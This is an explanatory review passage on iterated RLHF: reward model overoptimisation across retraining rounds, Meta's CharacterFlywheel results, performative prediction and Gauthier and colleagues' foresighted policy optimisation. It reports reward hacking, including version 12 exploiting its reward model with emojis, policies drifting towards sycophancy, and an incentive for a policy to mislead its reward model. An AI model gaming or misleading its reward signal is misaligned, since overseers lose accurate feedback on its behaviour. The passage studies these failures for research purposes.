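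More rounds usually mean more data, which could explain an improvement by itself. Anthropic tested this with two 52-billion-parameter policies that each relied on about 44,000 comparisons. For the first policy, all the compared answers came from early models. For the second, the comparisons were split evenly between answers from early models, answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and answers from policies trained in later rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so it mattered which answers people had judged as well as how many. Judging also became harder as the answers improved. The final reward model agreed with people on 74% of pairs from early models but only 67% of pairs from the later policies.

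*Llama 2* (2023), from Meta, describes five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Meta trained each one as new batches of human judgements arrived and its reward models improved. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* now describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers also update the test prompts and safety policies.

### A formula for the gain from rounds

Measuring reward model overoptimisation takes many judgements, so it is expensive to study with people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a six-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then trained policies against these smaller models.

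As a policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The gold score closely followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score gained since the start of training, in standard deviations. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The logarithm is natural. The constant α sets the gain per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks as the policy moves further. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because a policy that has moved far produces outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

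With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, for example, the gold score is 0.70 at d = 5, peaks at 0.74 near d = 7.4, falls back to 0.70 at d = 10 and is almost zero at d = 20.

Now suppose that developers split the same distance into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each one. Each round covers a distance of d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up all k rounds gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

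The gain from splitting is therefore β × d × log k. With β = 0.1, d = 10 and k = 4, it is 0.1 × 10 × 1.386, or about 1.39. If α is 0.3, four rounds raise the gold score from 0.70 to 2.08. Over a fixed distance, each extra round adds less. The second adds 0.69, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29.

The formula for k rounds assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up. The second assumption is plausible if each round continues in roughly the same direction, but later rounds may undo part of what earlier ones did. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to fail for very short rounds. If it held for them, a team could reach any score by dividing the same distance into enough rounds. They derived the formula from their single-round results and left others to test it.

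Retraining in rounds has no effect on the losses that α captures, such as those from random noise in the proxy. A KL penalty did not fix overoptimisation either. In these experiments the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

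### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Three years later, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi published *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which they describe as the first systematic study of overoptimisation across rounds. It wasn't obvious that retraining would keep helping, because it can also reinforce a reward model's errors, as Gauthier and colleagues describe.

The policy was a 410-million-parameter language model, and the main reward models had 70 million parameters. A seven-billion-parameter reward model simulated the human labeller. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the simulated labeller chose between them, and Wolf and colleagues trained a new reward model on the choices. They then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds, and tested the policies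 on 2,000 other instructions.

The KL penalty had a strength of 0.0001. At a KL divergence of 200, it would subtract only 0.02 from the reward, so the policies could move very far from the original model. In the first round, the labeller's average score collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original model kept positive scores at those divergences, whichever judgements the reward model had learned from.

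The experiment varied three choices: which judgements to keep, how to use earlier reward models, and where to restart the policy.

### Which judgements to keep

A team can train each new reward model on only the latest judgements, on all judgements so far, or on a sample of constant total size drawn from every round. Wolf and colleagues compared these options by using the newest reward model and restarting the policy from the original model each time.

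Training the reward model on all the judgements from every round worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Training on a sample from all rounds did slightly better than using only the latest judgements, but neither matched using them all. This ranking appeared by the second round. In another test, the sample included each instruction exactly once, which helped only a little.

Training the reward model on comparisons from every round can prevent a policy from relearning behaviour that earlier rounds corrected. Suppose the first policy learns to apologise too much, and the second round's labels penalise apologies. The second policy stops apologising, so the third round contains no apologies to compare. A reward model trained only on that round has no evidence about apologies and may overrate them again. The full pool still includes the second-round comparisons that penalised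 them.

However, most of the benefit in this experiment may have come from having more comparisons. By the fourth round, the full pool held 4,000 comparisons and the sample held 1,000. If variety were the main advantage, the sample's results should have been closer to the full pool's, because it also covered every round. Gao and colleagues' results provide some support for this explanation. Their reward models barely improved on chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and repeating a dataset four times didn't help, but using four times as much data did. This threshold may not apply to Wolf and colleagues' reward models, because the models and data were different, but 1,000 comparisons is a small dataset in either case.

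Because the pool keeps all earlier data and grows by the same amount each round, the fourth reward model takes about four times as much computation to train as the first. The extra computation is usually manageable when the reward model is much smaller than the policy, as it was here, but less so when the two are the same size.

### How to combine reward models

A team can keep its old reward models instead of its old judgements. Wolf and colleagues compared the newest reward model alone with three ways of combining it with the earlier ones. The first, a mean *ensemble*, averaged the scores that all the models gave each answer. The second took the lowest of those scores. The third averaged the models' parameters to produce a single network, which takes less compute because only one model has to run during policy training.

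An ensemble that averages the reward models' scores can pick a different answer from a method that takes the lowest score. In an invented example, the first round's reward model gives a needless apology 5 points, three later ones give it 1 point each, and all four give a plain answer 1.5 points. The apology wins on average score, 2 to 1.5, but the plain answer wins on lowest score, 1.5 to 1. However, if the first reward model scores a new and better kind of answer too low, higher scores from later models can't raise the minimum.

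With 70-million-parameter reward models, the mean ensemble and the averaged network gave no significant advantage over the newest model alone. All the approaches performed much the same up to a KL divergence of about 50. By contrast, in earlier experiments with a single round, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that cautious use of an ensemble, combined with a small KL penalty, prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance. In a single round, all the reward models can learn from the current policy's outputs, but across four rounds the oldest model scores answers from a policy that didn't exist when its training judgements were made, and its errors remain part of the average.

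Combining reward models helped more when the models were larger. With 160 million parameters, the mean ensemble and the minimum improved substantially, and by the fourth round both nearly matched the results of keeping all judgements. A team that can't keep old judgements, perhaps for privacy reasons, could therefore keep old reward models instead, if they are large enough.

### Where to restart the policy

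The remaining choice is where each round of policy training begins. Wolf and colleagues tried restarting from the original model, continuing from the latest policy, and starting from a point between the two ends of the previous round. For the last option, they set each parameter to

(1 − η) × its value at the start of the round + η × its value at the end

where η is between 0 and 1. If a parameter began at 2.0, training moved it to 3.0 and η is 0.5, the next round begins with it at 2.5.

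Restarting from the original model was the most reliable method. Policies carried forward in full overoptimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, and their average score from the labeller stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the original model, with the same kind of sampled judgements, improved every round. Starting from a point between the original model and the carried-forward policy gave steady improvement on average, but it didn't catch up with a full restart in four rounds and couldn't correct the runs that had overoptimised most.

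A better reward model may fail to fix an overoptimised policy because the policy no longer varies its outputs enough. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely after the policy has produced it and been rewarded. If a collapsed policy gives a sensible answer once in 100,000 attempts, 2,000 new answers have about a 2% chance of including one. The labeller will therefore usually have to compare bad answers with each other, and policy training will rarely produce a better one to reinforce. Wolf and colleagues observed this loss of variety in the policies they carried forward.

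The formula for k rounds, which assumes that each round continues from the last, also shows that long rounds can do damage. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, four rounds of distance 2.5 add 2.08 in total, but four rounds of distance 25 subtract 2.19, because each long round continues well past its peak. Retraining the reward model doesn't make up for training the policy too long between retrainings.

A full restart avoids this problem because it discards the policy's bad habits. It also discards what the policy learned correctly, so although the judgements accumulate, the policy has to relearn it from the reward model in every round, within the same number of steps. Wolf and colleagues call the full restart robust but limited, and they suggest that starting from a point in between could match or overtake it with more rounds or larger reward models. In their tests, larger reward models considerably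 improved the results of starting in between.

### Why the gains flatten

For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds. Each retrained reward model agreed more closely with the labeller, which left fewer errors for the next round to correct. The pool of judgements also grew by a smaller percentage each time, by 100% in the second round, 50% in the third and 33% in the fourth. Gao and colleagues' formula shows similarly diminishing gains, though it doesn't describe policies that restart from the original model. A 410-million-parameter policy may also have been approaching the best answers it could write.

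Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds, whatever the method. Wolf and colleagues put the reward model's scores and the labeller's on the same scale, then compared their full distributions, not just the averages. In every round, the two matched well while the policy's outputs resembled those in the latest judgements, but the match worsened again as the policy moved further away. Each new reward model is therefore reliable over a wider range of outputs, but a long enough training run can still take the policy outside that range. This is a reason to limit the length of each round even when earlier rounds have gone well.

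### What the simulation leaves out

The models were small, partly because four rounds for each seed took about 35 hours on one graphics processor. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with six billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, which suggests that policy size may not matter much. But they compared only two sizes and trained for one round. The size of the reward model clearly mattered in both studies.

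A simulated labeller is also more consistent than people. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, agents trained on human judgements often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated ones. Labelling errors, disagreements between contractors and an uneven pace of work may all have contributed. If the same were true for chatbots, a simulation would underestimate how many human judgements each round needs.

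A more basic problem is that the simulation defines the labeller's score as the truth, so it can't reveal cases where people prefer an answer that only looks right. New judgements from the same people would repeat that mistake, and the reward model would learn it more accurately.

The question judges are asked also affects what the reward model can learn. Early in Anthropic's project, many policies answered almost any sensitive message with the same exaggerated advice, such as telling users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. Crowdworkers had been choosing the more harmful of two answers, so their judgements showed what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply would look like. The team reduced the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best answer instead. Further rounds with the original question would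 probably have produced more of the same kind of evidence.

The simulated preferences also never changed, so an old judgement was as valid as a new one. When people's preferences change, there is a case for giving old judgements less influence, and keeping all of them may no longer be best.

### Rounds with human judges at Meta

Meta has since published evidence from a much larger system with human judges. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The policy and its main reward models each had 70 billion parameters. Trained annotators compared answers, and as new batches of judgements arrived, Meta retrained the reward models on all the judgements collected so far.

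The table shows how often four successive reward models agreed with annotators who judged answers in existing conversations. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on judgements up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
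| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model was much less accurate on the next batch than on the batches it had learned from. Accuracy was lower overall on judgements from annotators who chatted with the model themselves. On these, the September reward model scored 60.8% on the September batch and between 50.0% and 51.3% on the three later ones, about what guessing would achieve. Changes in the policy are one likely reason for the drops, but users' requests and the product's features also changed, and the figures don't separate these causes.

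Retraining restored the models' accuracy, and they kept what they had learned from earlier batches. Nie and colleagues credit this to annotation guidelines that stayed largely the same. The result fits Wolf and colleagues' finding, which favoured keeping all judgements, although Meta didn't report a comparison with reward models trained only on the newest batch.

A team can also miss an improvement if it tests a reward model on noisy labels. In a separate experiment at Meta, three annotators judged each pair. When the test used one annotator's label per pair, training raised accuracy from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where all three agreed, the same reward model's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%.

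Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased user engagement in week-long A/B tests. The exception was version 12. The reward model trained on users' conversations preferred version 12's answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, but on internal conversations the preference rate was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, the depth of engagement, which measures how much active users interacted with the chatbot, fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis.

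Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model. They changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data, and now aim for a preference rate of about 60%, with 65% as the limit. They treat a large gap between the two rates as a warning. Engagement recovered in the next three versions. The limit is a practical way to keep each round short, but it is based largely on one failure, and another system may need a different limit. Engagement is only the company's measure of success, so a version that increased it did not necessarily give better answers.

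Keeping the prompts current also helped. Meta trained two policies from the same starting point, one on conversations with the latest version of its chatbot and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The policy trained on newer conversations had 10.6% more depth of engagement and 1.6% more breadth (how regularly people used the chatbot) than the other.

Rounds can also be so short that updating is effectively continuous, much as in Christiano and colleagues' original method. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated both the reward model and the policy as each new choice arrived. With fewer than 20,000 judgements, their method matched ordinary RLHF trained on a fixed set of 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect this tenfold advantage to grow to a thousandfold with a million judgements. Continuous updating explains only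 part of the gain, because their method also estimates how uncertain the reward model is and requests the most informative comparisons.

### Correcting a reward model without new judgements

New judgements are expensive, so some researchers reuse old ones. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, using *importance weighting* to give more influence to those that resemble the current policy's outputs. The weights apply to training examples, not to reward terms.

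Suppose 90 comparisons involve short answers and 10 involve long ones, but the policy now writes long answers half the time. Counting each long comparison 5 times and each short one 0.56 times gives both kinds equal influence. For real text, the weight of a comparison is

(π_now(A) × π_now(B)) / (π_old(A) × π_old(B))

where A and B are the two answers, and the terms are their probabilities under the current policy and the one that wrote them. A reward model with limited capacity can't be accurate everywhere, so the weighting makes it concentrate on the outputs that policy training now needs it to judge.

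These weights can become so large that a few comparisons would determine the whole reward model. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise them to the power of 0.001 and apply another adjustment that limits large values. A comparison that is a million times as likely under the current policy then counts at most about 1.4% more, so the correction is much smaller than the example suggests.

The experiments tested the method on summarising posts and, with smaller models, on chatbot requests. An eight-billion-parameter reward model both supplied the judgements and evaluated the results. The table shows how often it rated the policy's summaries above reference summaries.

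| Policy | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

The figures for the smallest model are averages over three seeds, and those for the other models come from one seed each. Improvements on chatbot requests were smaller, about three percentage points with three stages. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied and evaluated the judgements instead, the smallest model's rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

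Part of the gain came from a change to the KL penalty, which Ackermann and colleagues applied after each stage relative to the latest policy instead of the original one. This let the policy move further. In a test with one seed, the change raised the rate from 59.6% to 67.5% even with the original reward model. Two stages with the corrected reward model reached 68.6%, and three reached 71.7%. The correction may therefore matter less than the main results suggest.

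Their policies also kept improving when carried forward from stage to stage, while Wolf and colleagues' policies got worse. The two experiments differed in the amount of data, the strength of the KL penalty and the length of training, so they don't show that carrying a policy forward always fails. Retraining more often didn't help Ackermann and colleagues either. Their results were better with 100,000 training samples between updates than with 25,000 or 50,000, perhaps because each update also reset a network that estimates future rewards, which then needed time to become accurate again.

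*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes another approach, which continually adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses during training. The policy improved faster on the true reward and did better on a separate test. Such methods can reduce the number of new judgements a team needs, but reweighting old comparisons can't show whether people would like something that none of the original answers includes, such as a long apology.

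## When a system shapes the feedback it is retrained on

In iterated RLHF, each new policy gives people different outputs to judge, so each round's judgements depend partly on the previous round's training. This loop may settle, oscillate or diverge. A system that has settled may still perform badly, because it no longer produces the outputs that would reveal a better option. Researchers have worked out when each of these outcomes occurs in simple systems and have begun to apply the results to language models.

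### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. If a bank expects a borrower to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. A traffic forecast can have the opposite effect, because drivers avoid the road with the predicted jam and the jam shrinks. The usual response is to retrain the model on newer data, but the retrained model then changes the data again.

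Suppose a bank forecasts a single number θ, the percentage of borrowers who will default. If it charged nothing extra for risk, 10% would default. Each point of forecast risk raises the interest rate, which adds ε points to the actual default rate. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is the average outcome, so each retraining gives

new θ = 10 + εθ

Starting from a forecast of 0, the result depends on ε:

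| ε | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | Settles at 20 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | Runs away |
| −0.9 | 10 | 1 | 9.1 | 1.8 | Swings, and slowly settles at 5.3 |

The traffic forecast corresponds to a negative ε, where θ is the predicted delay in minutes. When the forecast is 10 minutes, people stay away and the actual delay is 1 minute. The next forecast is therefore 1 minute, and people come back.

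A *stable point* is a model that stays the same when its developers retrain it on the data it produces. Here the stable point satisfies θ = 10 + εθ, so θ = 10 / (1 − ε). Each retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from this point by ε. With ε = 0.5, the forecast is within 0.02 of the stable point after ten rounds. With ε = −0.9, it is still 1.8 minutes away, because the distance shrinks by only a tenth each time. With ε = 1.2, the formula gives a stable point at −50, but retraining moves the forecast away from it. A real default rate would eventually reach a limit that the formula leaves out.

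### The condition for settling

Most models have many parameters, and their training loss may not be a simple squared error. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining still converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the *sensitivity*, the furthest the data can shift when the parameters move by one unit. The *smoothness* β limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss, and therefore how strongly it pushes the parameters to move. (This β is unrelated to the one that sets the strength of a KL penalty.) The *strong convexity* γ is the minimum curvature of the loss around its minimum. The smaller γ is, the further the parameters can move when the data change.

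Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If the bank's loss is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, so the forecast settles whenever ε is between −1 and 1.

Developers can raise γ by adding a penalty for large parameters. With ε = 1.2 and a penalty of 0.25 × θ², the bank's rule becomes new θ = (10 + 1.2θ) / 1.5. The forecast then settles at 33% instead of diverging. However, a forecast of 33% produces an actual default rate of 50%, so the penalty makes the forecast stable but not accurate. A KL penalty involves a similar trade-off.

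The guarantee depends on all its assumptions. If people react suddenly at a threshold, so that the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, no stable point exists and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues also construct a case in which the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped, and retraining jumps between two extremes however weak the feedback is. With limited data, their guarantee requires ε to be below half of γ/β, and retraining only gets close to the stable point.

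A team rarely knows ε in advance, but it can check whether successive updates shrink or grow. In the bank's first case, the forecast rises by 5 points and then by 2.5, a ratio of 0.5. In the second, it rises by 12 and then by 14.4, a ratio of 1.2. Updates that keep growing are a warning, even when each one improves the model's fit to the latest data.

### Why a stable point can be a bad one

With ε = 0.5, the bank ends up accurately forecasting a default rate of 20%. But half of those defaults happen only because the bank charges for the risk it forecasts. Retraining can't reveal this, because the forecast matches the data. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

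Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an *optimal* one, which has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it produces. They prove that the two are close together under some conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this guarantee can be too loose to be useful, by constructing a problem in which retraining converges to the worst possible model.

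An invented example of this construction is a publisher that chooses an amount of local reporting between 0 and 10 and whose audience settles at 0.8 times that amount. Its payoff is reporting × audience, minus half the square of reporting. If it treats the current audience as fixed, its payoff is highest when reporting equals the audience. Starting at 10, the publisher sees an audience of 8 and cuts its reporting to 8. The audience then falls to 6.4, so the publisher cuts its reporting again.

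| Reporting | Audience it produces | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 30 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| 6.4 | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each cut is the right response to the latest audience figures, but together the cuts leave the publisher with nothing. The problem meets the condition for settling because ε is 0.8 and β and γ are both 1. The distance guarantee only limits the gap between the stable and optimal amounts to at most 16, on a scale that runs from 0 to 10.

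Miller and colleagues conclude that a learner has to anticipate its effect on the data. They propose estimating how the data respond to the model, then using that estimate to choose the model. The publisher, for example, could try two levels of reporting and see that the audience changes with the level.

A system that anticipates its effects may still reach a result that people wouldn't want. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the bias of a coin depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, retraining settles on a forecast of 64% heads, which is accurate. The forecast with the lowest loss is 75%, although heads then comes up only 67.5% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. A recommender that anticipates its effects could likewise lower its loss by making its users more predictable.

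*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to policies, whose deployment can change both the rewards and the way one situation leads to the next. Repeated retraining with a stabilising penalty settles on a stable policy if both change smoothly with the policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) considers users who adapt gradually to a recommender or chatbot, so data collected soon after a release show only part of their response. One of its methods deploys the same policy several times before retraining. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that these methods are still designed to find a stable policy, and looks for an algorithm that reaches the optimal one.

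### Training on preferences that go in circles

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, derive a similar condition for language models. They study a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In each round, an answer becomes more probable the more often it beats the answers sampled for comparison. Three settings control the loop:

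- *s* is the strength of the update, equal to 1 divided by the strength of the KL penalty.
- *p* is the share of compared answers that come from the latest policy.
- *a* says how closely the reference model follows the latest policy, from 0 (it never changes) to 1 (the latest policy replaces it every round).

Retraining can make the policy cycle between answers if the majority's preferences are circular. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. When the policy mostly writes A, most comparisons involve A, and C does well against it. Training then shifts the policy towards C, which favours B in the next round, and later A again.

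For these three annotators, the result of Chen and colleagues says that the policy keeps swinging if

a² + s²p² / 108 > 1

With a fixed reference model, the policy swings only if s × p exceeds 10.4. If all comparisons come from the latest policy, that requires a KL penalty weaker than about 0.1. With a = 0.9, s × p only has to exceed 4.5, and with a = 1 the policy swings however small the updates are. Mixing in answers from an older source lowers p and can stop the swings.

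Their general guarantee covers any set of preferences:

a + (s × p / 2) × ‖A‖ < 1

where ‖A‖ measures how far the preferences are from an even split. For the three annotators it is 0.29, so with a fixed reference model the policy certainly settles when s × p is below 6.9.

When people agree on a clear ranking, the policy doesn't swing, but it can collapse onto the top answer. The concentration increases with s × p / (1 − a), which is ten times as large at a = 0.9 as at a = 0. With a = 1, the policy eventually gives the same answer every time. This is harmless if the question has one correct answer, but if the request is for a story, it removes variety that people value.

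Chen and colleagues simulated these updates for 118 sets of four answers with circular preferences and 4,924 with a consistent ranking, all based on human ratings. Stronger updates, more answers from the latest policy and a reference model that followed it more closely all increased the swings or the concentration. They compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, which makes circular preferences more likely, and did not train a language model. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the mathematics than for how often real training swings.

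### A game between the policy and the reward model

In iterated RLHF, people's judgements are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy. Gauthier and colleagues analyse this loop as a *leader-follower game*, or Stackelberg game. The policy leads by producing outputs, and the reward model follows by learning from judgements of those outputs. A good leader accounts for the follower's response, but ordinary training treats the current reward model as fixed.

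A one-variable version of their simplest simulation shows what can go wrong. The variable r is the amount of detail in an answer. True quality peaks at 10 when r is 3.46 and falls off on either side. The reward model scores an answer as w × r, so it can't represent a peak. The policy maximizes this score minus 0.1 × r², which stands in for a KL penalty, so it chooses r = 5w. After each round, retraining adjusts w slightly to bring the latest answer's score closer to its true quality.

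| Detail (r) | Reward-model score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| 3.46 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 4.99 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

At r = 2, the reward model scores the answer too low, so retraining raises w and the policy adds detail. The score is still far too low when the policy reaches the best amount of detail, so retraining raises w again and the policy goes past that amount. It stops at about 4.99, where the score matches the true quality of the only answer the policy gives. Further judgements of that answer therefore change nothing, although its quality is half of what the policy could achieve.

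Training would do much better if it accounted for how retraining changes the reward model. After retraining, the score of the chosen answer will match its quality, so the sensible target is quality minus cost. That difference is highest at r = 3.35, where quality is 9.96.

Gauthier and colleagues prove a similar result for outputs described by many numbers. In their idealised case, every output lies along the direction the reward model initially favoured. Retraining can change how far the policy goes in that direction, but it never provides evidence about any other direction.

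### The term that ordinary training leaves out

In symbols, θ stands for the policy's parameters, φ for the reward model's, and φ* for the values that φ reaches after retraining on the policy's outputs. J is the average reward minus the KL penalty, and F is the value of J once the reward model has responded. A small change in the policy changes F by

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

The term ∂J/∂θ is the ordinary *policy gradient*, the direction in which training normally moves the policy, and it treats φ as constant. The product that follows is the *steering term*, which captures how a change in the policy alters its outputs, how learning from those outputs shifts the reward model's parameters, and how that shift changes the policy's reward.

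Gauthier and colleagues show that including the steering term is equivalent to training the policy on a different reward, the *effective reward*:

effective reward of y = r(y) + g · I(y)

Here r(y) is the current score of output y, I(y) is how the reward model's parameters would shift if y had slightly more weight in its training data, and g is the direction of parameter change that most increases the policy's average reward. The product of g and I(y) is positive if learning from y would increase the policy's future reward, and negative if learning from y would reduce that reward.

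In a simplified version with squared error, the correction is

−(score − true quality) × k

where k measures how easily the score of y changes when the reward model's parameters change. Suppose answer A scores 8 but has a true quality of 5, while answer B scores 7 and has a true quality of 7. If k is 0.5 for both, A's effective reward is 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 and B's is 7. Ordinary training favours A, and training on the effective reward favours B.

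According to Gauthier and colleagues, leaving out the correction produces *alignment collapse*. The reward model's score equals true quality plus an error, and the policy gradient increases both, so the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Retraining corrects those scores, but by then the policy has moved to other outputs that the reward model hasn't learned to score accurately. The paper's abstract describes this loop as reinforcing the errors, but its appendix describes a chase between the reward model and the policy. The appendix's description is more convincing when the judgements are accurate, because accurate judgements correct the errors they cover.

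The argument depends on those judgements because, in practice, "true quality" in the correction means whatever the judges prefer. If they prefer flattery and the reward model hasn't fully learned this, flattering answers get a bonus and the policy becomes sycophantic sooner. Gauthier and colleagues also note that the exact steering term gives a bonus to outputs that push the reward model towards overestimating them. Anticipating the reward model's response can therefore create an incentive to mislead it, unless the judgements stay reliable.

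### Estimating the correction from two reward models

*Foresighted policy optimization* (FPO) adds an approximate steering term to the policy's objective. Computing the exact term requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter of the reward model, which is impractical for a large network. Gauthier and colleagues leave out the inversion and consider only how learning from an output would change that output's score. This gives the simpler correction above, but it still requires the output's true quality, which the reward model is only meant to estimate.

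The proposed solution is to compare two successive reward models. Retraining on an output moves its score towards the judges' opinion, so the direction of the change shows whether the old score was too high or too low. If an output's score falls from 8.0 to 7.6, the reward model was probably overrating it and may still be. A correction strength of 5 subtracts five times that 0.4-point drop, or another 2 points, which leaves the output at 5.6. An output whose score stays at 7.0 is not corrected, so it now ranks higher.

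For reward models that learn from comparisons, FPO uses the change in the gap between two answers' scores instead of the change in one score. The estimate strictly applies only to answers that the reward model has just been trained on, but FPO also uses it for new ones. In a test with a language model, the estimate correctly identified whether the reward model scored an answer too high or too low for 92.7% of 3,649 candidate answers.

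### Two tests of the correction

In the first experiment, a policy produced ten numbers, and true quality had a single sharp peak. The reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 training steps and the reward model received five new outputs. The reward model learned only from the latest 50 outputs, which covered the last ten rounds. With ordinary training, the policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away. With FPO, it ended close to the peak, and the result held over five random seeds.

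This comparison favours FPO because its correction used the true quality of each output, while the ordinary policy received only the reward model's score. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better information. A fairer comparison would have given the ordinary policy the same information in another form.

The second experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt, and training reinforced the answer with the highest score. One version of FPO had access to the simulated judge's preferences when it chose among the answers, and the other estimated its correction from successive reward models. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

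| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with judge access vs ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO without judge access vs ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with judge access vs FPO without | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The version without judge access matters more in practice, because it needs no judgements beyond those already used to train the reward model. Its lead is 41 answers out of 817, and almost half of the comparisons were ties. Gauthier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test for improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.057. They trained each method only once, so neither p-value accounts for variation between training runs.

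Scores on two general knowledge and reasoning tests barely differed among the three policies, so FPO probably did not gain truthfulness by losing other abilities. The experiment compares the policies at the end of training, so it doesn't show that the ordinary policy got worse during training or that ordinary training collapsed.

### How far the evidence reaches

The formula for the steering term assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that retraining leads to one best set of parameters. Gauthier and colleagues tested this assumption at 81 points in the ten-number simulation, and it failed at every one. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full formula's, with an average similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical. This supports the simplification, but it is weaker evidence about whether the full formula predicts how a neural network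 will respond to retraining, because the formula relies on the assumption that failed. The condition of Perdomo and colleagues has the same problem, because no positive sensitivity is below γ/β when γ is zero or negative.

In the language-model experiment, only the last layer of the reward model was trained, so its score was a weighted sum of fixed features. This makes the loss convex, which brings the experiment closer to the theory. But it also makes the reward model less flexible than one that can adjust all its layers, so the result may not carry over to the reward models that companies use.

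Another problem is that the simulated judge favoured answers the original model was likely to write. The judge was a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B, and it rated each answer by the probability it assigned to the text. Correcting the policy with these preferences pulls it back towards the original model, much as a KL penalty does. Gauthier and colleagues did not compare FPO with a run that had an explicit KL penalty, or with the model before training, so the advantage of the version with judge access may come partly from staying close to where it started.

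Caution may also have helped, because the instructions for the final comparison told Qwen to penalize confident false statements. In one published example, FPO with judge access declined to say which vaccines permanently alter a person's DNA, while the policy from ordinary training correctly answered that none do. Refusing avoids the penalty for a false answer, but it is less useful than answering correctly.

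### Why other experiments found that more rounds help

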